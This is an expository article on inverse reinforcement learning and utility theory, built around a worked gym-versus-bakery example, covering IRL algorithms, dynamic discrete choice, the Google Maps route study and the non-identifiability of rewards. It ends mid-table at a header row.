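# Recovering human utility functions from behaviour and from the brain: inverse reinforcement learning and the neuroscience of reward

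## Rewards, values and utility functions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out which goals would explain the behaviour of a person or animal. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the designer supplies a numerical reward and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. IRL works in the other direction, starting from observed behaviour and inferring the reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the idea in 2000, and it has become one of two routes to finding out what people value so that a machine can act on it. The other is to study the brain systems that generate reward in people and animals, and use the findings to guide the inference or build parts of those systems into an AI.

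For some tasks the reward is already known, so nobody needs to infer it. In chess it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs that train on this alone beat every human player. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) contrasts chess with an example from Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which it is far from clear what reward to write for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A slightly wrong reward can lead to bad results, because the program maximises the reward it has, even if its designer meant something else. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

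Sometimes the goal has too many parts to write down. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a team used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting reward function has 360 million parameters, and recommendations based on it improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

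A machine could also copy what people do without modelling what they want, which is known as imitation learning. But copied behaviour gives little guidance once circumstances change. Economists know this from dynamic discrete choice, their own version of IRL, which dates from the 1980s. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour is a poor guide to what Danes would do under a lower one. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues therefore inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute the effects of other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, bring in more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

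### A person, a gym and a bakery

Suppose each day a person at home (H) goes to either the gym (G) or the bakery (B), then returns home. Over many days, she chooses the gym 73% of the time.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice with five parts. The first is a set of states, here H, G and B. The second is a set of actions. At home she can set out for the gym or the bakery, and from either place she can only go back. The third is a set of probabilities, p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Her trips always succeed, so these are all 0 or 1. The fourth is the reward function r(s, a), which assigns a number to each action in each state. Let setting out for the gym have reward 1 and everything else 0. The fifth is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, here 0.9, that makes later rewards count for less.

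The word "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the state is described, not on the world. If sore legs kept her from the gym on the day after a workout, "home" would have to be split into two states, one rested and one sore.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Hers is 0.73 for the gym and 0.27 for the bakery when she is at home. An observer with enough patience can learn the policy by counting, but cannot see the rewards. What the model assumes her to pursue is the expected discounted return, the sum

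r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward of the present step, r₁ that of the next, and so on. Each of her days takes two steps, out and back, so a gym visit tomorrow adds 0.9² = 0.81 to today's total and one the day after adds about 0.66.

Two further functions summarise the future. V(s) is the return she can expect starting from state s, and Q(s, a) is the return she can expect if she takes action a in state s and follows her policy from then on. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties them together:

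Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

The first sum runs over the possible next states and the second over the available actions. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to.

Going home from either place has no reward, so V(G) = V(B) = 0.9 × V(H). Therefore

Q(H, gym) = 1 + 0.9 × V(G) = 1 + 0.81 × V(H)

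Q(H, bakery) = 0 + 0.9 × V(B) = 0.81 × V(H)

and the two differ by exactly 1. V(H) cancels, which means that the gap does not depend on what she does on later days. The levels do. With her actual policy V(H) = 0.73 + 0.81 × V(H), which gives V(H) ≈ 3.84 and Q values of about 4.11 and 3.11. If she went to the gym every day they would be about 5.26 and 4.26.

Going every day is also the best she could do. For an optimal policy, the second line of the Bellman equation becomes V(s) = max Q(s, a), where the maximum is over actions. This version has a single solution, which can be found by starting from any guess for V, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the new guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. An optimal policy in an MDP generally picks one action per state, so her 27 bakery days need explaining. The usual explanation in IRL is that people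 make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more value. In the standard form of this assumption, a person choosing between two actions whose Q-values differ by 1 picks the better one 73 times in 100.

### Reward, value and utility

Reward and value are easy to confuse because both are numbers for how good something is. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto compare reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgement of how pleased one should be to be in a given state. Our gym-goer gets no reward for leaving the gym or the bakery, yet V(G) and V(B) are both about 3.46, because each place leads home, which offers the next chance of a workout. Rewards are logically prior to values because a value function predicts rewards, but decisions are based on values.

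A person's body presumably computes her rewards, but Sutton and Barto count that computation as part of the environment rather than the agent. They place anything the agent cannot change at will outside it, however much the agent may know about how it works. This matters for attempts to recover utility functions from the brain.

The concept of utility comes from economics and philosophy. A utility function represents a person's preferences by assigning higher numbers to outcomes she prefers. Economists once used "utility" to mean an amount of pleasure. In modern usage, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), preferences are basic and the numbers represent them. Any numbers in the right order can represent a person's ranking of outcomes. Representing how strongly she prefers one outcome to another requires more than a ranking, and the standard method uses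 lotteries.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a choice of holidays to explain how utility is measured. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She can have either Bangkok for certain or a gamble between the other two. If she is indifferent when the gamble gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 0.75; with the ends at 1 and 5, it is at 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, and only the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful. For the same reason, two people's utilities have no common scale. Both may have exactly these preferences even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad option.

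John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s when this procedure works. A utility function exists, with the utility of every lottery equal to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes, if and only if the person's preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
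- **Continuity.** If B falls between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, with the same probability, never changes which of them she prefers.

Transitivity has the best-known defence, which is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap around the circle and end up with the option she started with and less money. Continuity is more plausible than it first appears. Few people would say that they would risk their lives for $10, but most would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. Completeness is harder to defend when the options differ in kind. It is not obvious that a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Independence sounds compelling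 in the abstract, but many people violate it in well-known experiments.

A utility function over whole courses of events is still not a reward function, which has to work one step at a time. Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is the conjecture that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what it would take for this to be true. Given the four conditions, one can always define the reward of a step as the utility it adds to the history so far, but such a reward may depend on the entire past. For a reward that depends only on the latest step they need a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step in front of two possible futures, and the difference in utility between those futures must shrink by the discount factor for that step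 and otherwise stay as it was. In symbols, for a step t followed by a history h,

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

Earlier the same year, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a closely related result in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). If the past never alters how someone ranks possible futures, a reward and a multiplier at each step are enough to encode their preferences. The multiplier scales the value of everything that follows. A constant discount factor, such as 0.9, is the special case in which the multiplier is the same at every step.

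Some preferences fail the test. For example, someone might enjoy a pastry more the day after a workout than the day after another pastry. Then no single number for "set out for the bakery from home" can be right. Adding yesterday's outing to the state fixes the model, but an observer will think to add it only if they suspect that it matters.

### Revealed preference

Economists inferred preferences from choices long before IRL existed. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to states of mind. On the simplest version of revealed preference, a person finds X at least as good as Y if she chooses X from some menu that also contains Y. Her choices must then be consistent, and the usual test is the weak axiom of revealed preference: if she chooses X when Y is available, she must not choose Y and reject X from any other menu that contains both.

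Sensible people can fail this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the bowl or nothing, and politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her taste for apples is the same in both cases, but taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two.

This method reveals very little about the person at home. She sometimes chooses the gym and sometimes the bakery from the same menu, so each counts as at least as good as the other, and she counts as indifferent between them. The result would be the same whether she went to the gym on 51 days in 100 or on 99. IRL reveals more about her preferences because it uses how often she makes each choice and where each choice leads.

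The deeper dispute is over whether preference is anything more than choice. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer wrote in 2008 that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous, a view that the philosopher Hausman (2012) criticises. One argument against it is that choices also depend on beliefs. A woman who walks to the bakery because she wrongly thinks the gym is shut has not revealed any special liking for bread. Another is that people have preferences about things they can't choose, such as which ticket wins a lottery. The dispute also bears on completeness. A person facing two options has to do something, so her preferences are automatically complete if they are just her choices. But if a preference is a judgement about which option is better, she may not have made one.

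### Human values in the ordinary sense

By their values, people usually mean things like honesty, family, health or fairness, which they care about and would stand by on reflection. The technical terms reward, value and utility are all narrower. The reward of 1 for setting out for the gym is compatible with her valuing her health, enjoying the company there, or keeping a promise to a friend, and these motives would lead to different behaviour if the friend moved away. The "value" in "value function" also differs in meaning from the everyday word. V(G) and V(B) are equal, but this doesn't mean that she cares about bread as much as about exercise.

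A person's preferences, even stable and consistent ones, do not settle what is good for that person. Choices also reflect concern for other people, tradition and moral commitment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that preference cannot be closely tied to both choice and the chooser's own welfare. Some philosophers instead consider the preferences a person would have after calm, fully informed deliberation. Those may be closer to the person's values, but there is no easy way to compute them from current preferences.

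Some values may also be impossible to put on one scale. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference, as between an apple and a banana, from having no preference, and mention justice and mercy as a pair that the philosopher Ruth Chang has discussed as incomparable. A reward function can't represent this distinction, because it either assigns two options the same number or assigns one a higher number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means accepting that one can only encode goals in which everything is comparable and commensurable.

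## How inverse reinforcement learning works

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Given a record of what someone did and a Markov decision process (MDP) that describes the setting but lacks a reward function, the task is to find the reward function that the person was maximising. Ng and Russell wanted to use this to discover what an animal or a person is after, and to teach a machine a skill by showing it an expert at work.

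### Which rewards make a policy optimal

The easy case is the one in which the observer knows the whole policy and the policy is optimal. Ng and Russell attach rewards to states, so for the moment the person from the last section gets her reward for being at the gym, and none for setting out. Write the rewards as a column R with one number per state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under her policy, and P_a the matrix if she took some other action a. The Bellman equation is then V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Her policy is optimal if no other action ever leads to better states, so P₁V has to be at least as large as P_aV in every state. (Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* goes through this proof.) Substituting for V gives the condition

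(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The observer knows everything here except R, and R enters linearly, so finding a suitable reward means solving a set of linear inequalities, which computers can do quickly.

If she went to the gym every day, the condition would reduce to R(G) ≥ R(B). This puts no limit on R(H). A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, because every choice is then equally good. Russell recognised in 1998 that behaviour does not determine a unique reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

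Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose, among the rewards that pass, the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from its rivals. In each state, take the gap in value between where the observed action leads and where the next best one does. Add up the gaps, and subtract a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards, which favours simple rewards with many zeros. For the daily gym-goer the quantity to maximise is

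R(G) − R(B) − λ(|R(H)| + |R(G)| + |R(B)|)

with some cap on the size of each reward. If λ is below 1, the answer puts R(G) at the cap, R(B) at minus the cap and R(H) at zero. If λ is above 1, all three are zero. So the method can get the order right, but the sizes come from the cap and the penalty, which the observer chose.

It also has trouble with her actual behaviour. She goes to the bakery on 27 days in 100, and the only rewards that make both outings optimal have R(G) = R(B), which means she is indifferent, the same result as with revealed preference. Rawat and Rust relay a general criticism from Brian Ziebart and colleagues that margin methods require the demonstration to clearly beat every alternative, whereas real demonstrations are noisy and the observer's description of the situation leaves out things the expert cared about.

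### Why infer a reward instead of copying

Copying an expert is much simpler than inferring their reward function. The observer records which action the expert took in each state and trains a program to predict it. But Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that following an expert driver's exact path would be useless, because the traffic is different every time. The driver's priorities still apply in new traffic, such as how much a safe distance matters relative to speed, or being in the middle lane relative to the inconvenience of changing lanes. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could write down how much weight to give each priority.

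Errors also accumulate when a program copies an expert's behaviour. A program that makes a small error ends up somewhere the expert never was, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make another. The resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task, according to a result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell that Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) cite in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They also give another reason to learn rewards instead of policies. A policy for driving to the airport is no help in driving to the station, so a table of policies needs a separate entry for every destination. The reward for a stretch of road is the same wherever the driver is heading, so a route planner can use the same rewards to find a route to any destination.

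A machine that learns a person's reward might do better than the person. If the gym-goer's reward is 1 for the gym and 0 for the bakery, and her bakery days are lapses, then a planner with that reward would go to the gym every day and collect a return of 5.26, compared with her 3.84. The planner does better only if she went to the bakery by mistake and not because she wanted to. Abbeel and Ng guarantee only that the machine will do about as well as the expert.

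### Matching features

Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r = w · φ, where φ lists the features, such as "has just hit another car" or "is in the middle lane", and w holds the unknown weights. The return of a policy is then w · μ, where μ is the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted number of times each feature occurs. If a machine's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, then its return is within ε of the expert's for *any* weights of length at most 1, so the machine can match the expert's performance without knowing the expert's weights.

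The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If the margin is below ε, stop.
2. Solve the MDP with those weights as the reward, to get a new policy.
3. Compute the new policy's feature expectations and add it to the collection.

At the end, some mixture of the policies in the collection has feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

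The algorithm needs only one round for the gym example. The two features are setting out for the gym and setting out for the bakery. Her discounted counts are 0.73/0.19 ≈ 3.84 and 0.27/0.19 ≈ 1.42, where 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². Suppose the algorithm starts from a policy of going to the bakery every day, with counts of 0 and 5.26. The weights that best separate her from this policy are equal in size, positive for the gym and negative for the bakery. The best policy under those weights is to go to the gym every day, with counts of 5.26 and 0. Her counts lie on the line between those of the two policies, 73% of the way towards the gym. No weights can now separate her from both policies, so the algorithm stops. It outputs a random choice, made once at the start, between going to the gym forever, with probability 0.73, and going to the bakery forever, with probability 0.27.

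This policy matches her averages perfectly but behaves nothing like her. The weights don't describe what she wants either, since in the simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two versions of the algorithm, the final weights are zero. They acknowledge that the algorithm need not recover the true reward.

The method has two strengths as a way of acquiring a skill. First, the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Abbeel and Ng tested it on a grid of 16,384 squares with 64 features. With that many features, their bound guarantees a return within a tenth of the largest possible one, with 95% confidence, from about 100,000 demonstrations. This is a worst-case figure, and it would be the same for a grid a thousand times larger with the same features. Second, if the features leave out something the expert cares about, performance falls only in proportion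 to how much the missing part matters.

### Boltzmann rationality and Bayesian IRL

To learn from the bakery days, one needs a model of how people come to choose the worse option. The standard one is Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for the energies of molecules has the same shape:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. With β = 1, a gap in Q of 1 gives the gym-goer's 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A later section covers the ways people depart from this rule.

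Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir built Bayesian IRL on this formula in 2007. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function before seeing any behaviour. For each candidate, they solve the MDP to get the optimal Q-values, and the formula then gives the probability of the person's actions if that candidate were true. Multiplying by the prior and rescaling gives the posterior:

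P(r | data) ∝ P(r) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ; r)

where the product runs over all observed choices. Say that the gym's reward is 0, 1 or 2 with equal prior probability, that the bakery's is 0, and that β = 1. The observer's beliefs then develop like this:

| Reward for the gym | Before any data | After 10 days, 7 at the gym | After 100 days, 73 at the gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 25% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 33% | 56% | 99.97% |
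| 2 | 33% | 18% | 0.02% |

The output is a probability for each candidate reward, so a machine can tell when it has too little evidence to act on. The calculation is easy with three candidates, but nobody can try them all when there are millions, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from the posterior with a random walk that spends more time on the more probable rewards. They also showed that Ng and Russell's margin method is a special case that picks the single most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards of zero in most states.

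### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues took a different approach in 2008, returning to feature matching. Many policies match the gym-goer's averages. One is to toss the coin once and follow the result every day, and another is to toss it again every morning. They proposed choosing the policy with the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the behaviour is, arguing that any other choice would assume a pattern for which there is no evidence. Over 30 days, the single toss has an entropy of 0.84 bits and the daily tosses have 25, so this principle selects the daily tosses, which is how the gym-goer was assumed to behave.

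If nothing happens by chance except the person's own choices, the distribution with the highest entropy makes each course of action τ exponentially more likely the higher its reward:

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ)

Here f(τ) counts the features along the way, θ holds their weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(τ)) over all possible courses of action, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To fit θ, the observer looks for the weights that make the observed behaviour most probable. With f̄ for the average feature counts in the data, the average log-probability is

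L(θ) = θ · f̄ − log Z(θ).

The gradient of the first term is f̄. For the second,

∇ log Z(θ) = Σ f(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ) = Σ P(τ) f(τ),

which is the feature count that the model itself expects. Hence

∇L(θ) = f̄ − E[f(τ)],

observed features minus expected features. If people take motorways more often than the model expects, the weight on motorways goes up. L has no false summits, so small steps uphill lead to the best fit, and there the gradient is zero and the features match.

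For the gym, the only feature is whether she went that day. At θ = 0 the model's predicted probability that she goes is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23. Adding the gradient to θ raises the prediction to 56%, and the next gradient is 0.17. After ten of these updates θ is about 0.90, and it converges to ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99, where exp(θ)/(exp(θ) + 1) = 0.73. This is close to the example's original reward of 1, but only because β = 1. If the observer had assumed β = 2, the estimate would have been half as large and would have fitted the data just as well.

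Summing over every course of action is impossible in anything much bigger than this, so the usual algorithm works backwards through the MDP with a softened Bellman equation, in which a smooth function replaces the maximum:

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The Q-values have the same definition as before, and the probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). A second pass runs forwards from the start and computes the expected count of each feature. When chance affects the outcome of an action, the 2008 formula biases the model towards risky actions, because it spreads probability over chance outcomes as well as choices. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the entropy of the choices.

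Bayesian and maximum-entropy IRL make the same predictions in the gym example but can differ elsewhere. Suppose drivers have three equally good routes to work. One turns left at the first junction, and the other two turn right and divide at a second junction. Under the Bayesian formula, left and right are equally good, so half the drivers take the left-hand route and a quarter take each of the others. Under maximum entropy, a third take each route, because the soft value of turning right includes a bonus for having two good ways to continue. The Google Maps study offers some evidence about which prediction is closer to how people drive.

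### Avoiding the inner problem

All of these methods use nested loops. Each time the algorithm changes its estimate of the reward, it has to solve the MDP again to predict behaviour under the new estimate. This can take hours for a robot arm or a city.

The deep versions replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network, which can work from raw inputs such as camera images. This change alone leaves the inner loop in place. Guided cost learning, introduced by Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel (2016), shortens the loop by improving the policy for only a few steps after each change of reward. It corrects for the unfinished policy by giving more weight to the policy's samples that the current reward makes likely.

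Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning, also from 2016, trains two networks against each other. One produces behaviour. The other, the discriminator, takes a state and an action and estimates whether they came from the expert. The first network uses the discriminator's score as its reward, and the two improve in alternation until the discriminator does no better than chance. The method requires the ability to try actions in the environment, but not a model of it. But by the end of training, the discriminator gives every action the expert takes the same score, one half, so nothing resembling the expert's reward remains.

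In 2018 Justin Fu and colleagues fixed this by splitting the discriminator into two parts, one for the reward and one for the value of where an action leads. In one test that Rawat and Rust describe, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk from demonstrations, and then the experimenters disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely with Ho and Ermon's method, but it learned a new way to crawl when it retrained on the reward that Fu's method had recovered. The proof that the split recovers the right reward holds only if nothing happens by chance and the reward depends on the state alone, and few human decisions meet those conditions.

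### What economists already had

Economists had the soft Bellman equation two decades before Ziebart. In dynamic discrete choice, which John Rust introduced in 1987 with a study of when a bus company's maintenance manager replaced engines, the person makes no mistakes at all. Each time she chooses, every option has its ordinary reward plus a private bonus ε(a), which she knows and the observer doesn't. She takes the option with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). Rust assumed that the bonuses are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a spread of σ. The probability that a given option comes out on top is then

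π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

and the expected value of being in a state, before she knows that day's bonuses, is V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ). With σ = 1 these are the maximum-entropy equations, and in general σ plays the part of 1/β. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models assign the same probability to every sequence of states and actions. No amount of watching could tell them apart.

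The two interpretations have opposite implications for whether an assistant should steer her to the gym every day. If the bakery days are mistakes, then with the fitted reward of 1 for the gym, her outings are worth 0.73 on average, and the assistant would raise that to 1. If Rust is right, and she had some good reason to want a pastry on those days, she gets ln(e + 1) ≈ 1.31 per outing by choosing freely, bonuses included, and the assistant would lower that to 1. In 2015, Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay added a third interpretation, deriving the formula for someone who has to make an effort to learn which option is better.

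Rawat and Rust agree with the economists' interpretation, and see no reason why a person should care about the entropy of her own behaviour. Economists also ran into the inner loop problem early. Rust's original algorithm solves the MDP again for each trial reward, as Ziebart's does. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller avoided this by first estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data, then using them to calculate the future part of each Q-value. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, their method does the slow calculation only once. Economists mostly use the estimated reward to predict how people would respond to a new policy, such as a car tax, while machine learning researchers use it to train programs.

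### Hundreds of millions of roads

In the Google Maps study, Barnes and colleagues treated each of about 200 million stretches of road as a state and each permitted turn as an action. They trained on 110 million trips from a two-week period and set aside another 10 million for testing. They kept the reward for every road at zero or below so that drivers in the model would want to reach their destination. Training took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

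Barnes and colleagues measured the "16 to 24%" improvement in route quality by counting a recommended route as correct only if it matched the driver's actual route exactly, from start to finish. Worldwide, recommending the fastest route was correct for 38.9% of car trips. Adding penalties that engineers had tuned by hand, for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, raised this to 42.8%. The IRL model reached 49.6%, a relative gain of 16% over the hand-tuned version, or just under 7 percentage points. The 24% is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, and comes from nine test cities because Google had no worldwide data for them. An exact match is a demanding test, since the average car trip in the data covered about 100 stretches of road. The test measures how well the model predicts the routes people take, and nobody asked the travellers whether they liked the recommended routes better.

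Methods that allow for noisy choices did better than a margin method, but differed little among themselves. With the richest reward model, the margin method matched 46.8% of car trips in the nine cities, the Bayesian method 49.9% and maximum entropy 50.1%. For two-wheelers, the Bayesian method was slightly ahead of maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues' own algorithm is a compromise that weighs all possible routes for a limited number of steps, then assumes the driver takes the best route from there. With a limit of ten steps, it matched 50.3% of car trips and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. They suggest that drivers may think in a similar way, considering many options nearby and only a rough plan beyond. This is plausible, but the algorithm beat the next best method by only about a quarter of a percentage point. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap that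 large about one time in twenty, an estimate Barnes and colleagues consider conservative.

The choice of reward function made a larger difference. In the nine cities, a simple weighted sum of road features matched 45.5% of car trips, and a neural network matched 46.3%. Adding a separate adjustable number for every permitted turn from one stretch of road to the next raised this to 50.3%. These numbers make up nearly all of the 360 million parameters. Some of them must reflect things that drivers like or dislike and the map leaves out, but when the researchers looked at the largest ones, they found errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly listed a road as private property. The road had a gate, but it was never closed and drivers used the road anyway, so the model gave it a large positive adjustment. This improves the directions, but the adjustment reflects the open gate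 rather than a preference of the drivers.

The trips also came from people who were using Google's navigation. Some of them presumably followed its directions, in which case the model partly learned to predict the routes that an earlier version of Google Maps recommended.

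## Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

In the last section, the reward that best fitted the gym-goer's behaviour was about 1 for setting out for the gym and 0 for everything else. Infinitely many other reward functions fit just as well, and watching her for longer would not rule them out. Identifiability is the question of whether data, however plentiful, would single out one reward function. To separate it from the problem of having too little data, assume that the observer already knows her policy exactly, along with the transition probabilities and the discount factor of 0.9. Assume also that she is either perfectly rational or Boltzmann rational with β = 1. (An observer who didn't know how she makes mistakes would have even more candidates to consider, as a later section explains.)

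### Zero rewards, scale and constants

A reward of zero everywhere fits anything a perfectly rational person does. It doesn't fit here if we assume Boltzmann rationality, because if all her rewards were equal, she would go to the gym on half of all days, and she goes on 73%.

An observer generally learns more about the rewards of someone who makes mistakes in a known way than of someone who never makes any. If a woman choosing each day between the gym and the bakery is perfectly rational and always goes to the gym, any positive reward for the gym and zero for the bakery would fit her behaviour, as Cao and colleagues point out. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she chooses the better option more often but not always, and the observer can infer how much better the gym is for her from the share of days she goes to the bakery.

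Doubling every reward doesn't change what a perfectly rational person chooses. For a Boltzmann-rational person, it has the same effect on choices as doubling β, so an observer who knows β can infer the scale of her rewards from her choices. An observer who doesn't know β can still predict her choices, but has no basis for weighing her rewards against someone else's.

Adding 1 to every reward raises the value of every state by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so it doesn't change her choices. This holds only if the constant applies everywhere. If a player gets an extra reward of 1 for each minute of a game but not for the time after it, the player has a reason to make the game last longer.

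### Potential shaping

Now suppose that she gets nothing out of setting out, and what she enjoys is the workout. Take away the reward of 1 for setting out and put a reward of 1.11 on the next step, which she spends at the gym before going home. (The exact figure is 1/0.9, to make up for the discount on a reward that comes one step later.) Then

Q(H, gym) = 0 + 0.9 × V(G) = 0.9 × (1.11 + 0.9 × V(H)) = 1 + 0.81 × V(H)

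which is the same as before. Q(H, bakery) hasn't changed either, so she still goes to the gym 73% of the time. Her behaviour therefore can't show which of the two she enjoys.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the general pattern, potential shaping, in 1999. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. In the example, Φ(G) = −1.11 and the other two potentials are zero. Setting out for the gym now has a reward of 1 + 0.9 × (−1.11) = 0, and the step from the gym back home has 0 − (−1.11) = 1.11. Over a whole course of action, the additions cancel in pairs:

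(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on where she starts, so it is the same whatever she does next. Adding a constant is a special case. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to every reward.

The gym example is small enough to write down every reward function that fits. Let x be how much more reward she gets for setting out for the gym than for the bakery, and y how much more she gets for her time at the gym than at the bakery. Both trips lead home, so everything later cancels and the gap in Q is x + 0.9y. A Boltzmann-rational person who chooses the gym 73% of the time has a gap of 1, and so

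x + 0.9y = 1.

This is all we can infer from her behaviour. She may love the ride there (x = 1, y = 0) or love the workout (x = 0, y = 1.11). She may even love the ride so much that she puts up with a workout she hates (x = 2, y = −1.11).

### The identification theorem

Shaping is also the only ambiguity left once β, γ and the transition probabilities are known. Kang credits this theorem to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding result for maximum-entropy models. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ lead to the same policy if and only if there is some Φ for which

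r₂(s, a) − r₁(s, a) = γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for every s and a.

Shaping leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. It lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in a state, so the differences in Q between actions stay the same, and the choice probabilities depend only on those differences.

For the other direction, recall that in the maximum-entropy model the probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

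r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

If two rewards lead to the same policy, their equations share the log π term. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels that term and leaves only the value functions, so the two rewards differ by a shaping term with Φ = V₁ − V₂.

The same formula gives a reward r that fits her choices whatever numbers v(s) we put in place of V. Substituting this r into the softened Bellman equation gives back v(s), because the probabilities of the actions add up to 1. That equation has only one solution, so v is the value function for r. An observer who knew how good each state was for her could work out all her rewards, but her choices give no information about how good the states are. Cao and colleagues also count how many unknowns the policy leaves. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, and the policy supplies only n(k −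 1) independent numbers, which leaves n, one for each state.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward log π(a | s), which is −0.31 for setting out for the gym and −1.31 for setting out for the bakery. Rawat and Rust use this reward as a warning, because it fits any behaviour perfectly and takes no work to find. It describes a person with no foresight. For a chess master, it would describe someone who likes particular moves in particular positions and doesn't care about winning.

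### When the difference matters

It makes no difference which of these rewards a machine uses unless circumstances change, but people want to infer rewards largely because circumstances do change. The table gives the share of days on which the gym-goer would set out for the gym in various new circumstances, assuming she knows about the change. If she can't get into the gym, she goes to the bakery next door.

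| Circumstances | She enjoys setting out (x = 1, y = 0) | She enjoys the workout (x = 0, y = 1.11) |
|---|---|---|
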